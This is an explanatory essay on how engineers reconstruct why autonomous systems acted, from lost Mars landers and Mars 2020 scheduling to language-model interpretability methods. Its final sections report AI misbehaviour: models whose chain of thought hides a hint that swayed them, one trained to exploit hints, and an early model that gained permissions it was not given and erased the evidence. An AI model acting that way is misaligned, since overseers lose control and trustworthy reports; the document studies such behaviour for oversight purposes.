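NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Shortly before entering the atmosphere, it turned to the correct angle for entry, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. Controllers expected it to land 12 minutes later and start sending data 24 minutes after that, but they never heard from it again.

Mars Polar Lander had no telemetry for its descent. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the project had a very tight budget and decided to spend nothing on work that didn't directly help the lander reach the surface safely. Senior managers at NASA and JPL agreed to this.

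The review board listed 33 ways the lander could have failed. With no data from the descent, it judged each one by whether the design and testing looked robust and whether the function had worked on the way to Mars. A failure was "implausible" if both answers were yes, "plausible" if both were no, and "plausible but unsupported" otherwise. The board rated seven failures plausible, 24 plausible but unsupported, and only two implausible. It couldn't even rule out that the lander had never separated from the stage that carried it to Mars, though it thought this unlikely.

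The most likely of the seven possible causes was an early engine shutdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they could briefly trigger the touchdown sensors. The software began checking for touchdown at a height of 40 metres, and if it had kept the earlier false signal, it would have shut down the engines there. Engineers missed the error because they had not tested this software with the lander in its flight configuration. The board had little doubt that this happened, but called it only the probable cause because no flight data confirmed it.

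The lander could have settled the question if, in the few seconds before impact, it had sent a record of the engine shutdown time, its estimated height and the state of the touchdown sensors. The searches afterwards were a poor substitute. A camera in orbit around Mars photographed more than 300 square kilometres of terrain, but the lander would have covered only one or two pixels. Researchers at Stanford University thought they had picked up a faint signal, but it came from their own receiver.

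The board accepted that leaving out descent telemetry made sense for a project with so little money. But it called the decision indefensible for NASA's Mars programme as a whole, because when the lander was lost, the designers of later landers had no information about what had gone wrong. Its main recommendation for the next lander was to add descent telemetry.

### Schiaparelli: from a false altitude to the parachute release

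Schiaparelli, the lander that released its parachute because of a false altitude, sent telemetry during its descent until about six seconds before it crashed. The orbiter that had carried it to Mars received the signal. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the published version of the inquiry's report, traces the failure through the following steps.

1. At 14:45:23 the parachute deployment began, and the lander swung faster than its rotation unit could measure. The unit raised a flag, and while the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was really swinging back and forth. The estimate of the lander's orientation ended up about 165° wrong, as if it were almost upside down.
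2. The radar came on at 14:46:19 and measured sensible distances to the ground. To turn a distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. With an error of 165°, a distance of 4 kilometres straight down would become an altitude of 4 × cos 165°, or about −3.9 kilometres.
3. A check comparing the radar with the lander's other estimates failed for more than five seconds. The software had a rule for this case, which was to use the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible. A flag at 14:46:46 marked this step.
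4. At 14:46:49 the lander released its parachute, because the estimated altitude was below the limit for doing so.
5. The thrusters started at 14:46:51 and stopped three seconds later. The rule for stopping them used the lander's estimated energy, calculated from its altitude and speed, and the negative altitude put this far below the threshold.

The telemetry contained the values that the software had used, and the investigators had the software's rules. Together these were enough to explain the parachute release without a full decision trace. ESA also reproduced the lander's behaviour by simulating the control system's response to the false information. If the lander had used a more complex planner, the investigators might also have needed a record of the options it considered.

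The investigators could also check whether the rotation sensor had broken. The sensor and the accelerometers were in the same unit, some distance from the lander's centre of mass, so any swinging also affected the accelerometers. The rotation calculated from the accelerometers agreed well with the sensor's readings, which meant the lander really had swung that fast. The Mars Polar Lander board had no such readings to compare.

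The telemetry didn't show why the flag had stayed up so long, so the investigation also depended on records from the ground. Engineers had believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had recorded its actual duration when they accepted the unit from its supplier. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

The lander could send only 8 kilobits per second during the descent, and it stored other data to send after landing. The inquiry recommended matching the live telemetry to what operators need to observe in each phase. It also recommended simple on-board checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within one second. These resemble the limit checks on the ground, but an alarm on Earth would have come too late to save the lander.

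### Voyager 1: a signal with no readable data

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data from more than 24 billion kilometres away. NASA (2024) reports that controllers could tell that it was still receiving commands and otherwise operating normally. The fault was in the flight data subsystem, one of the spacecraft's three computers, which packages all the science and engineering data for transmission. The unreadable data therefore gave no reason to think that the rest of the spacecraft had failed.

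On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command they called a "poke". A radio signal takes 22.5 hours to reach Voyager 1 and as long to return, so they saw the result on 3 March. One part of the data stream had changed, but it wasn't in the spacecraft's usual format and they weren't sure what it was. NASA says an engineer at the Deep Space Network, which runs the antennas for distant spacecraft, decoded it. By 10 March the team knew it contained the computer's entire memory, including its code and the current values of its variables.

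NASA first described the poke as an attempt to make the computer work around a corrupted section, and later as a request for the memory readout. If the first account is right, the team was somewhat lucky to get the readout.

The team compared this readout with one from before the fault and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted. They suspected a single chip. A readout shows what the memory contains but not how it got that way, so the engineers couldn't determine whether a particle from space had hit the chip or it had worn out after 46 years.

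The engineers decided to move the affected code elsewhere in the memory. No free area was large enough for all of it, so they split it up, beginning with the part that packages engineering data. They sent that part on 18 April, and two days later they received readable information about the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months.

An engineer building a new system can prepare for this kind of fault by saving a memory snapshot while everything works. The system should also have a command that sends raw memory without using the software that formats ordinary telemetry.

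### Protected recorders

Aircraft carry flight data recorders so that investigators have a record even after a crash. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka propose an equivalent for robots and autonomous systems that would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. They argue that investigators will need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who is accountable. They also think the public is unlikely to trust robots without this kind of transparency.

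The device can be simple. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes it as a data logger and compares it with the event data recorders in cars. Researchers in the RoboTIPS project have built and tested several versions, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, and Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that they have drafted an open standard. A shared format would let outside investigators read a robot's record without relying on its manufacturer to interpret it.

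How much an investigator can explain from a recording depends on which internal states the recorder stores. Camera images and wheel speeds might show how a delivery robot hit a pedestrian. To find out why it didn't brake, an investigator would need to know whether its software had detected the pedestrian and what other actions it had evaluated, so the recorder should also store the decision trace.

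The best place to keep a protected record depends on who can get to it. An aircraft can carry its record in a strong case because search teams can usually recover the recorder. Nobody could collect a recorder from the Schiaparelli lander's crash site, so investigators worked from the data the lander had already sent to the orbiter. The program that runs a software agent can send each entry to a second machine as soon as it is written, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them.

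Engineers can also make tampering visible by storing a hash of the previous entry with each new one. A hash is a short code calculated from an entry's contents. If somebody later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This only exposes changes made after the program writes an entry, so it doesn't help detect a value that the software calculated wrongly, like Schiaparelli's negative altitude.

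## Deriving explanations from planners and rule-based controllers

A decision trace can hold hundreds of entries, but an operator who asks why a rover turned right usually wants two or three of them. If engineers can inspect the system's decision mechanism, a program can pick out those entries by a fixed procedure, and anyone can check the result against the mechanism. The right procedure depends on whether the system chooses between stored plans, compares the costs of new ones or places activities on a timeline. It also depends on whether the people writing the explanations can read the controller's code.

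### Reading reasons from an agent's goals and plans

Many controllers follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. The agent's beliefs are what it holds to be true about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer writes plans beforehand, each with a condition, and the agent picks a plan whose condition is true according to its beliefs.

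*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents these plans as a tree, with the main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom. Its example is an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The agent can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, using either its own staff card or a colleague's. It can also get better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or buy good coffee at a shop if it has money.

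Suppose the agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen, and somebody asks why it fetched the card. The program starts at that action in the tree and collects four kinds of reason:

1. The goals above the action. The agent wanted kitchen coffee. The program leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee, because "kitchen coffee" already implies it.
2. The conditions that made the action possible. A staff card was available, and the agent had its own.
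3. The conditions that ruled out other options. Ann was not in her office.
4. The preferences between options that were open. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two of these six reasons remain. The agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so neither the wish for kitchen coffee nor Ann's absence can explain the choice between them. The program finds the point in the tree where the two options branch and drops the goals and conditions they share. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person asking found nothing odd about those.

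The saving grows with the size of the tree. In 1,000 random trees that Winikoff generated, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

The preferences are the least reliable part of these explanations because the program infers them from the agent's choice. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the program infers a preference for the kitchen. This is correct only if the agent compared the two. Many agents take the first plan whose condition holds, and Winikoff has a separate type of branch for them, which produces no preferences. If an engineer labels such a branch wrongly, the explanation will include a preference that doesn't exist in the software.

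A program also needs information about a decision to explain it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes sending all of a robot's information through one component, the Central Executive. It contains a BDI agent, which makes the decisions, and an Explainer, which stores the sensor data, the beliefs and the plan that each event triggered. Other components may exchange data directly if they also send it to the Central Executive. The design uses neural networks only for narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. The paper leaves building the architecture to future work.

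The Explainer could also answer questions about actions the robot hasn't taken. In one example, a nuclear inspector asks a rover "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" There is no decision to look up, so the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out. It then reports that the plan failed because X is closer to a drum of radioactive waste than the rules allow. Engineers could test the agent on every safety rule this way in simulation. But the answer depends on the agent's map. If the map has a drum in the wrong place, the agent could correctly refuse to go to X and still drive too close to the real drum.

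### Why waypoint C and not waypoint B

In the main example from Luckcuck and colleagues, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings at waypoints. On the way from A to B, its sensors report an obstacle, and it goes to C instead. When the operator asks why, the rover could answer that there is an obstacle between A and B and that it must not collide with obstacles.

This explains why the rover didn't drive straight on, but perhaps it could have gone around the obstacle. If the planner compares costs, a better answer compares its plan with the best plan that does what the operator expected. An engineer finds that second plan by adding the operator's alternative to the problem as a constraint and running the planner again.

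The figures here are invented. The rover is at A and must take readings at B and C, then finish at the exit. The direct aisle from A to B uses 4% of the battery, and a longer route around the storage racks uses 13%. A to C uses 6%, B to C 5%, B to the exit 5%, and C to the exit 3%. The rover believes that an obstacle blocks the direct aisle, so it plans to visit C, then B, then the exit, which uses 6 + 5 + 5 = 16% of the battery.

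1. The engineer restores the planner's inputs as they were at the time, including the belief about the obstacle. With today's map, the planner would be solving a different problem from the one the rover faced.
2. The engineer turns the question into a constraint: "B must be the first waypoint."
3. The planner solves the problem again with everything else unchanged. Its best plan now goes around the racks to B, then to C and the exit, for 13 + 5 + 3 = 21%.
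4. The engineer compares the two plans. Visiting B first would have used 5 percentage points more of the battery.
5. The engineer removes the belief about the obstacle and runs the planner once more without the constraint. It now goes to B first, for 4 + 5 + 3 = 12%.

| Plan | Rover believes the direct aisle is blocked | Rover believes the direct aisle is clear |
|---|---|---|
| C first, then B (the rover's plan) | 16% | 16% |
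| B first, then C (the operator's alternative) | 21% | 12% |

The explanation is then "Going to B first would have used 21% of the battery instead of 16%, because an obstacle blocked the direct aisle."

The fifth step is needed to justify the word "because". If the direct aisle used 9% instead of 4%, going to B first would use 17% even with the aisle clear, so the rover would have gone to C first anyway. The aisle would still be blocked and the fourth step would still give a gap of 5 points, but the obstacle would have made no difference to the decision.

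The second step also needs care because "instead of B" can mean several things. If the operator meant "why didn't you use the direct aisle?", the constraint is different and the planner finds no plan, so the answer is the conflict between the obstacle and the rule against collisions. An interface can ask the operator which question they meant. Sometimes the alternative scores exactly the same as the original plan, in which case a tie-breaking rule decided between them. The alternative can also score better, which means that the planner missed a better plan.

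None of these runs can show that the obstacle was never there, because they all start from the same restored inputs and repeat any mistake in them. Perhaps the vision software mistook a strip of reflective tape on the floor for a box. The explanation would still be faithful, since the rover went to C because of that belief, much as Schiaparelli released its parachute because of a false altitude. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the perceived obstacle along with the explanation. The wording can also help. Their rover's answer begins "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle", so the operator knows where to look if something seems wrong.

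### A user study in which explanations did not raise trust

Winikoff also tested whether the shorter, contrastive explanations serve people better. He recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed 104 of 161 responses. Each participant read about six decisions, three by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and the third got none. Software chose the reasons for each explanation from a tree of goals and plans, and the English wording was written by hand.

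Participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But when asked which they preferred, they favoured the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full one for two others, and had no clear preference for the remaining two.

For one decision where participants favoured the full explanation, the contrastive one covered only why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that applies equally to tossing. Winikoff suspects that participants had never considered tossing, and so got an answer to a question they hadn't asked. He recommends letting the user name the alternative.

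Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above the level in the group that got none. For two of the six decisions, participants who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who read no explanation. This could be chance, since the p-values were about 0.010 and 0.012, and a strict correction for testing six decisions would require a value below 0.0083. But Winikoff cites an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation. He speculates that long or complicated explanations put people off.

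Two aspects of the study warrant caution about its trust results. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to a short and a long set of trust questions disagreed, which is a debatable filter when trust is a main outcome. The systems were also trustworthy, so the study couldn't test whether explanations help people catch a wrong decision, where Mercado and colleagues found the largest benefit.

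### Why an activity was not scheduled

When a scheduler puts an activity at a bad time, the operator can often tell from its place on the timeline which constraint somebody forgot to enter, but a missing activity has no place on the timeline to examine. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) describe Crosscheck, a tool that JPL built to explain missing activities to the people who plan the Perseverance rover's work.

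The scheduler schedules activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards. An activity cannot be scheduled if the ones already on the timeline leave it no suitable time. Crosscheck therefore has to identify which earlier activity ruled out the last suitable time and which constraints conflict.

Crosscheck finds the earlier activity by running the scheduler on shorter lists. Suppose the missing activity is 40th in the order. Crosscheck first tries to schedule it after only the first 20 or so. If it fits, the problem comes from a later activity, and if it doesn't, the problem is among those 20. Halving the range each time finds that activity in about six runs. The planners then know they have to change something at or above that point in the list, because changing only lower-priority activities can't help.

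The halving method assumes that adding activities always makes scheduling harder, which isn't always true. For example, one activity may need the drill stowed, and another may stow it. Crosscheck handles this by ignoring such a requirement until the shortened list contains every higher-priority activity that could meet it. Heating may be a harder case. Reich and Chien (2025) note in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that activities using the same heated parts can share a warm-up, so adding an activity could reduce the heating a later one needs, which could in principle mislead the search.

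Crosscheck then looks for the conflict among seven kinds of constraint, each of which gives a set of times when the activity could run. Suppose a 30-minute observation has to take place between 10:00 and 12:00, and after a drive that ends at 12:30. It also needs the arm, which is free from 9:00 to 15:00. Each constraint alone leaves enough time, so Crosscheck tries them in pairs and finds that the permitted hours don't overlap with the time after the drive. It reports those two constraints and leaves out the arm.

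If every pair had worked, it would have tried groups of three, and so on. This is quick because seven constraints make only 127 combinations. In realistic plans, the conflicting group never had more than three members. The planners could fix the conflict in the example by widening the permitted hours or moving the drive. Agrawal and colleagues point out that some changes are more realistic than others. For instance, planners can often widen a time window but are less likely to be able to change which activities may run during a radio session.

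Sometimes a time satisfies all seven constraints, but running the activity then would drain the battery below its minimum or exceed the power limit. Crosscheck reports these problems too, along with conflicts over sleep periods and heating. A low battery rarely has a single cause, so the tool lists everything that used energy up to that moment, largest first. In one of the paper's examples, warming up the arm and the parts used for driving accounts for about 92% of the listed energy. The scheduler adds these warm-ups automatically, so someone who looked only at the activities they had requested would miss the main cause.

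The energy list can also include activities that did not contribute to the shortage. Activities that used energy before the battery fully charged cannot have caused a later shortage, but the 2020 version of Crosscheck still listed them. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

The evidence that Crosscheck helps is informal. In weekly sessions during development, science planners could usually tell from its notes what they needed to change. Terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling, and new users needed training. Nobody compared planners with and without the tool, so it is unknown how much time it saves or how many errors it prevents.

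Crosscheck also explains only the schedule made on Earth. The rover has scheduled its own activities since October 2023, and *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. The ground and onboard schedulers use the same basic method, but *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that what happens on board can vary greatly from the ground schedule.

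If an activity fit in the schedule computed on Earth but the rover dropped it, engineers need the rover's own inputs to find out why. They also need to know which scheduling run dropped it, because the rover reschedules about 16 times on an average Martian day. Reich and Chien describe a diagnostic tool that reruns the onboard scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight and recovers every step.

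### When a planner has no goal behind its choice

Perseverance's onboard planner doesn't backtrack, because its computer is slow and has other critical work to do. This can lead to scheduling choices that serve no mission goal. Suppose the most important activity is an hour of photography at any time between 9:00 and 15:00, and the next is an hour-long measurement that must start at 9:00. The planner schedules the photography at 9:00 and then has no room for the measurement. Starting the photography an hour later would have made room for both.

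The rover skipped the measurement because the planner schedules each activity at the earliest permitted time and doesn't go back to move it. The photography ranked higher, but it didn't need that hour, so a scientist who asks about the skipped measurement won't find the answer in the mission's goals and priorities. The designers had a good reason to build the planner this way, but it had nothing to do with the photography or the measurement.

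*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may expect the planner to be clever about saving heat or time awake, and then be surprised by how "dumb" it is. JPL therefore teaches its operators to expect activities to start as early as permitted nine times out of ten, even when a later start would use less energy.

A program that always explains decisions by goals would do harm here. "It started early to save energy for the drive" sounds sensible, and an operator might plan the next day around it, but the system made no such calculation. "It used the earliest permitted time" is less satisfying but true, and the operator can see from it that changing the permitted hours would change the result.

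The engineer can still rerun such a planner with the operator's alternative, and in this example the result would show that everything fits if the photography starts at 10:00. The engineer should use the same planner for the comparison, because a more powerful one can show that a better schedule existed but not why the rover's planner failed to find it.

### MIRIAM: explanations from an expert's commentary

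All the methods described so far require access to the controller, but operators often buy their software from a company that may not share the code and regularly adds new behaviours. Researchers have tried to explain such controllers without that access, first by asking an expert and later by fitting a model to recorded behaviour.

MIRIAM uses the first approach, checking its expert's decision tree against the mission's current state and history to find possible reasons. The same tree can explain why something hasn't happened. In a second sample dialogue from Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, the operator asks why the vehicle is not doing a GPS fix and learns that it isn't allowed to do one while travelling to the next point.

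That answer is the expert's hypothesis about the controller, and watching more missions may never test it. If no fix is due during any recorded transit, the recordings look the same whether or not the rule exists. An engineer could settle the question in a simulator by starting a transit with a fix overdue and checking whether the vehicle surfaces.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues predicted that operators would find these explanations natural because the expert is also an operator, but their 2018 paper reports only informal feedback and no controlled test of this. Users suggested that words such as "likely" might lower their confidence in the system. The researchers planned to study whether MIRIAM should list every possible reason or only the nearly certain ones.

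### Fitting a surrogate tree to a vehicle's behaviour

The second approach is to fit a surrogate model, in this case a decision tree, to recordings of what the vehicle did. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, outlined the method and tried it in simulation. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, tested a fuller version on two uncrewed boats on the Charles River in Boston. It works like this:

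1. A program listens to the messages that the vehicle's software components exchange. It records five facts, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle has found an obstacle, together with what the vehicle is doing, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree of questions about those facts. Each branch ends in one of six behaviours.
3. During a mission, the program follows the current facts down the tree to a behaviour.
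4. It stores the result as a set of labelled values, for example "avoid obstacle; obstacle found; 14:05".
5. A set of grammar rules turns the values into a sentence, such as "The vehicle is avoiding an obstacle because it found one at 14:05".

For the 2023 work, the researchers recorded 5,056 sets of facts from ten simulated missions. The tree identified the vehicle's behaviour correctly about 90% of the time, and small neural networks were not meaningfully better. On 1,331 records from the river trial, the tree was right 99% of the time.

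The trial was easier in one respect, because it didn't include holding position, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation. The percentages are also a poor measure of the tree's usefulness to operators, who mostly ask for explanations when the behaviour changes. The simulated missions averaged 22.5 minutes, so the program made a record about every 2.7 seconds, and most records repeat the one before. If a mission has 500 records and 20 changes of behaviour, a tree that is wrong at half of the changes and right everywhere else still scores 98%.

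One of the four explanations the researchers published is false. The boat had already begun its survey, but one of the recorded facts caused the tree to misidentify what it was doing. In some simulations, the vehicle met an obstacle, replanned and carried on with its objective, but the tree failed to detect this. The researchers think both kinds of error probably came from some internal state of the software that they hadn't recorded. They had chosen the five facts with the help of a tree based on an interview with an expert at the company that makes the software, so the expert's account was probably incomplete too.

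Gavriilidis and colleagues also tried using Shapley values to find the reason for each prediction. These values divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. For the false explanation, the tree had used three facts, but the Shapley values gave credit only to the current objective. In another case, where the prediction was right, the tree needed only one fact and the Shapley values added two more. Both methods describe the surrogate, so neither can show which facts the vehicle's controller used.

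A surrogate can even predict every behaviour correctly while giving the wrong reason for it. Suppose a controller surfaces for a GPS fix whenever the vehicle's position estimate becomes too uncertain. In calm water that might happen every 20 minutes, so fitting a tree to such missions could produce the rule "surface 20 minutes after the last fix". The tree would predict every ascent in those missions, but its explanation would be wrong each time. The error would show only in a strong current, when the vehicle surfaced after 8 minutes. An engineer can look for such errors by simulating missions in which two possible reasons would lead to different behaviour, in this case by changing the current while keeping the schedule the same.

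The 2023 framework also answers "what if?" questions, such as what the vehicle would do if it found an obstacle now. These answers deserve more suspicion than the others, because the tree will give one even if the question describes a situation that never came up in the recordings.

If the company that makes the controller cooperates, logging the rule or plan behind each change of behaviour is more useful for explanation than improving a surrogate model.

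## Getting reasons from neural networks

A neural network has no rule or plan that a program could log. If an agent built on a language model decides to delete a folder, the decision comes from arithmetic on activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. An engineer who runs the model on their own hardware can record all of them. If the network has 60 layers and computes 5,000 numbers per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), a job of 10,000 tokens produces 3 billion numbers, none of them labeled "goal" or "constraint". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that activations are difficult to understand.

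Winikoff's program could explain why the coffee agent went to the kitchen, because a programmer had written "Ann is in her office" as a condition. Nobody writes such conditions for a trained network. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs are good. Developers can easily record the network's activations, but even they find it hard to work out what a pattern of activations means.

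One method for planners that carries over to neural networks is rerunning the decision with one input changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that does this for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were called "max" and "min". Because a language model can answer differently each time, the program collected 30 answers, and 26 contained the error. After it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

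An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. But a person or program has to suspect the parameter names first, and an agent's input may run to thousands of lines. They might get ideas about what to test from the agent's written reasoning, its activations or its answers to questions about itself.

### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. It reads like a decision trace, so an operator may take it for one. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint:

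1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought admits to using the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers where it does.

If a model switches its answer to C because a professor suggested it, but explains the switch only in terms of chemistry, its explanation is unfaithful even if the chemistry is correct.

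*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models followed hints, such as an expert's supposed answer, without mentioning them. In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were also longer than the faithful ones, so an operator shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.

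Young's own results are more varied. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions and six types of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Overall, the models acknowledged suggestions from the user 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the six types of hint.

These figures depend on how the answers are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers, and the resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of that size could easily reverse the order of two models that are 10 points apart, though it can't account for a gap of 50 points.

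Which text the operator keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. An operator who saved only the final answers would have lost most of the admissions. Some operators can't save the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only a summary of the chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary may leave out hedging and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

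The hint test can show that a chain of thought left out one planted influence, but not that the rest of the text is accurate. It is also uninformative when the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, for the same reason that the plain but-for test failed when a vehicle had both a leak and a GPS fix due. Improvements on planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

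An engineer can test the reason an agent gives for a particular decision. Suppose the agent that had to free disk space writes that it will delete the old builds because they are the largest folder it is allowed to delete. On a copy of the server, the engineer adds a 30 GB folder of logs that the agent is also allowed to delete, and runs the decision 30 times. If the agent still chooses the 23 GB of old builds nearly every time, their size didn't determine the choice. The word "old" in the folder's name might have, and the engineer can test that by renaming the folder.

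The engineer can also change the reasoning text. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot from task to task. If a model gives the same answer with most of its reasoning removed, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

### Probes show what is present, not what is used

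A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from many examples, label each example, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The result is a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of their values that is high when the property is present and low when it isn't.

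Li and colleagues built probes for a model that looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They fed the model its own earlier reasoning and tried to tell from the activations whether that reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may simply have detected the words the model was reading.

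To test whether the model used this information, the researchers fixed the activations' value along the probe's direction at its average, so that it no longer varied between cases, and had the model write a new analysis. Its verdict on the code changed in 15 of 59 cases. Interfering with a network almost anywhere changes some of its outputs, so the researchers also did this with five random directions, each of which changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The difference was borderline (p = 0.051). The evidence was slightly better for the written reasoning, where the model no longer identified a vulnerability in 13 of 27 cases (p = 0.034).

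### Swapping a spider for an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues obtained much clearer effects with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

They first measured how small changes to the activations in one layer affect the network's final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix, J. For an activation h, the lens then calculates

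scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final layer into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into proportions that add up to 1. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the network for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the readout from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, left everything else unchanged, and let the network finish. Its answer changed from 8 to 6.

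Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" component contained a trace of the number 8, so that swapping it had only replaced one answer with another. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the model apparently worked out the animal first and used it to find the number. Over 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

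A word can appear in the readout without being a reason for the output. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. An operator who saw "Spanish" in the readout and assumed it explained the continuation would make the same mistake as with a pending GPS goal in a vehicle's log.

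A word's absence from the readout doesn't prove much either. The model could continue a text and break the lines at roughly the right width without any number appearing there. Numbers appeared only when someone asked about the line length. The lens also detects only single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to express.

### Decoders that write sentences

A list of words still leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces sentences instead. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original.

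Auditors already use these decoders. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case where an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it hadn't been given and then removed the evidence. A command log could show the removal, but the decoder's descriptions also characterised it as an attempt to avoid detection.

Such a description may not be accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the right description of an activation. The model succeeded in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the right description with one or more claims made false, it succeeded only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The training reward probably explains the difference, because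 it favours descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, and a description can do that well while being wrong about the details.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, during training, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also contain more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors with a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The improvement applies to claims that a reader can check against the text the model was processing, which include "the text is about a wallet audit" but not "the model wants to avoid detection".

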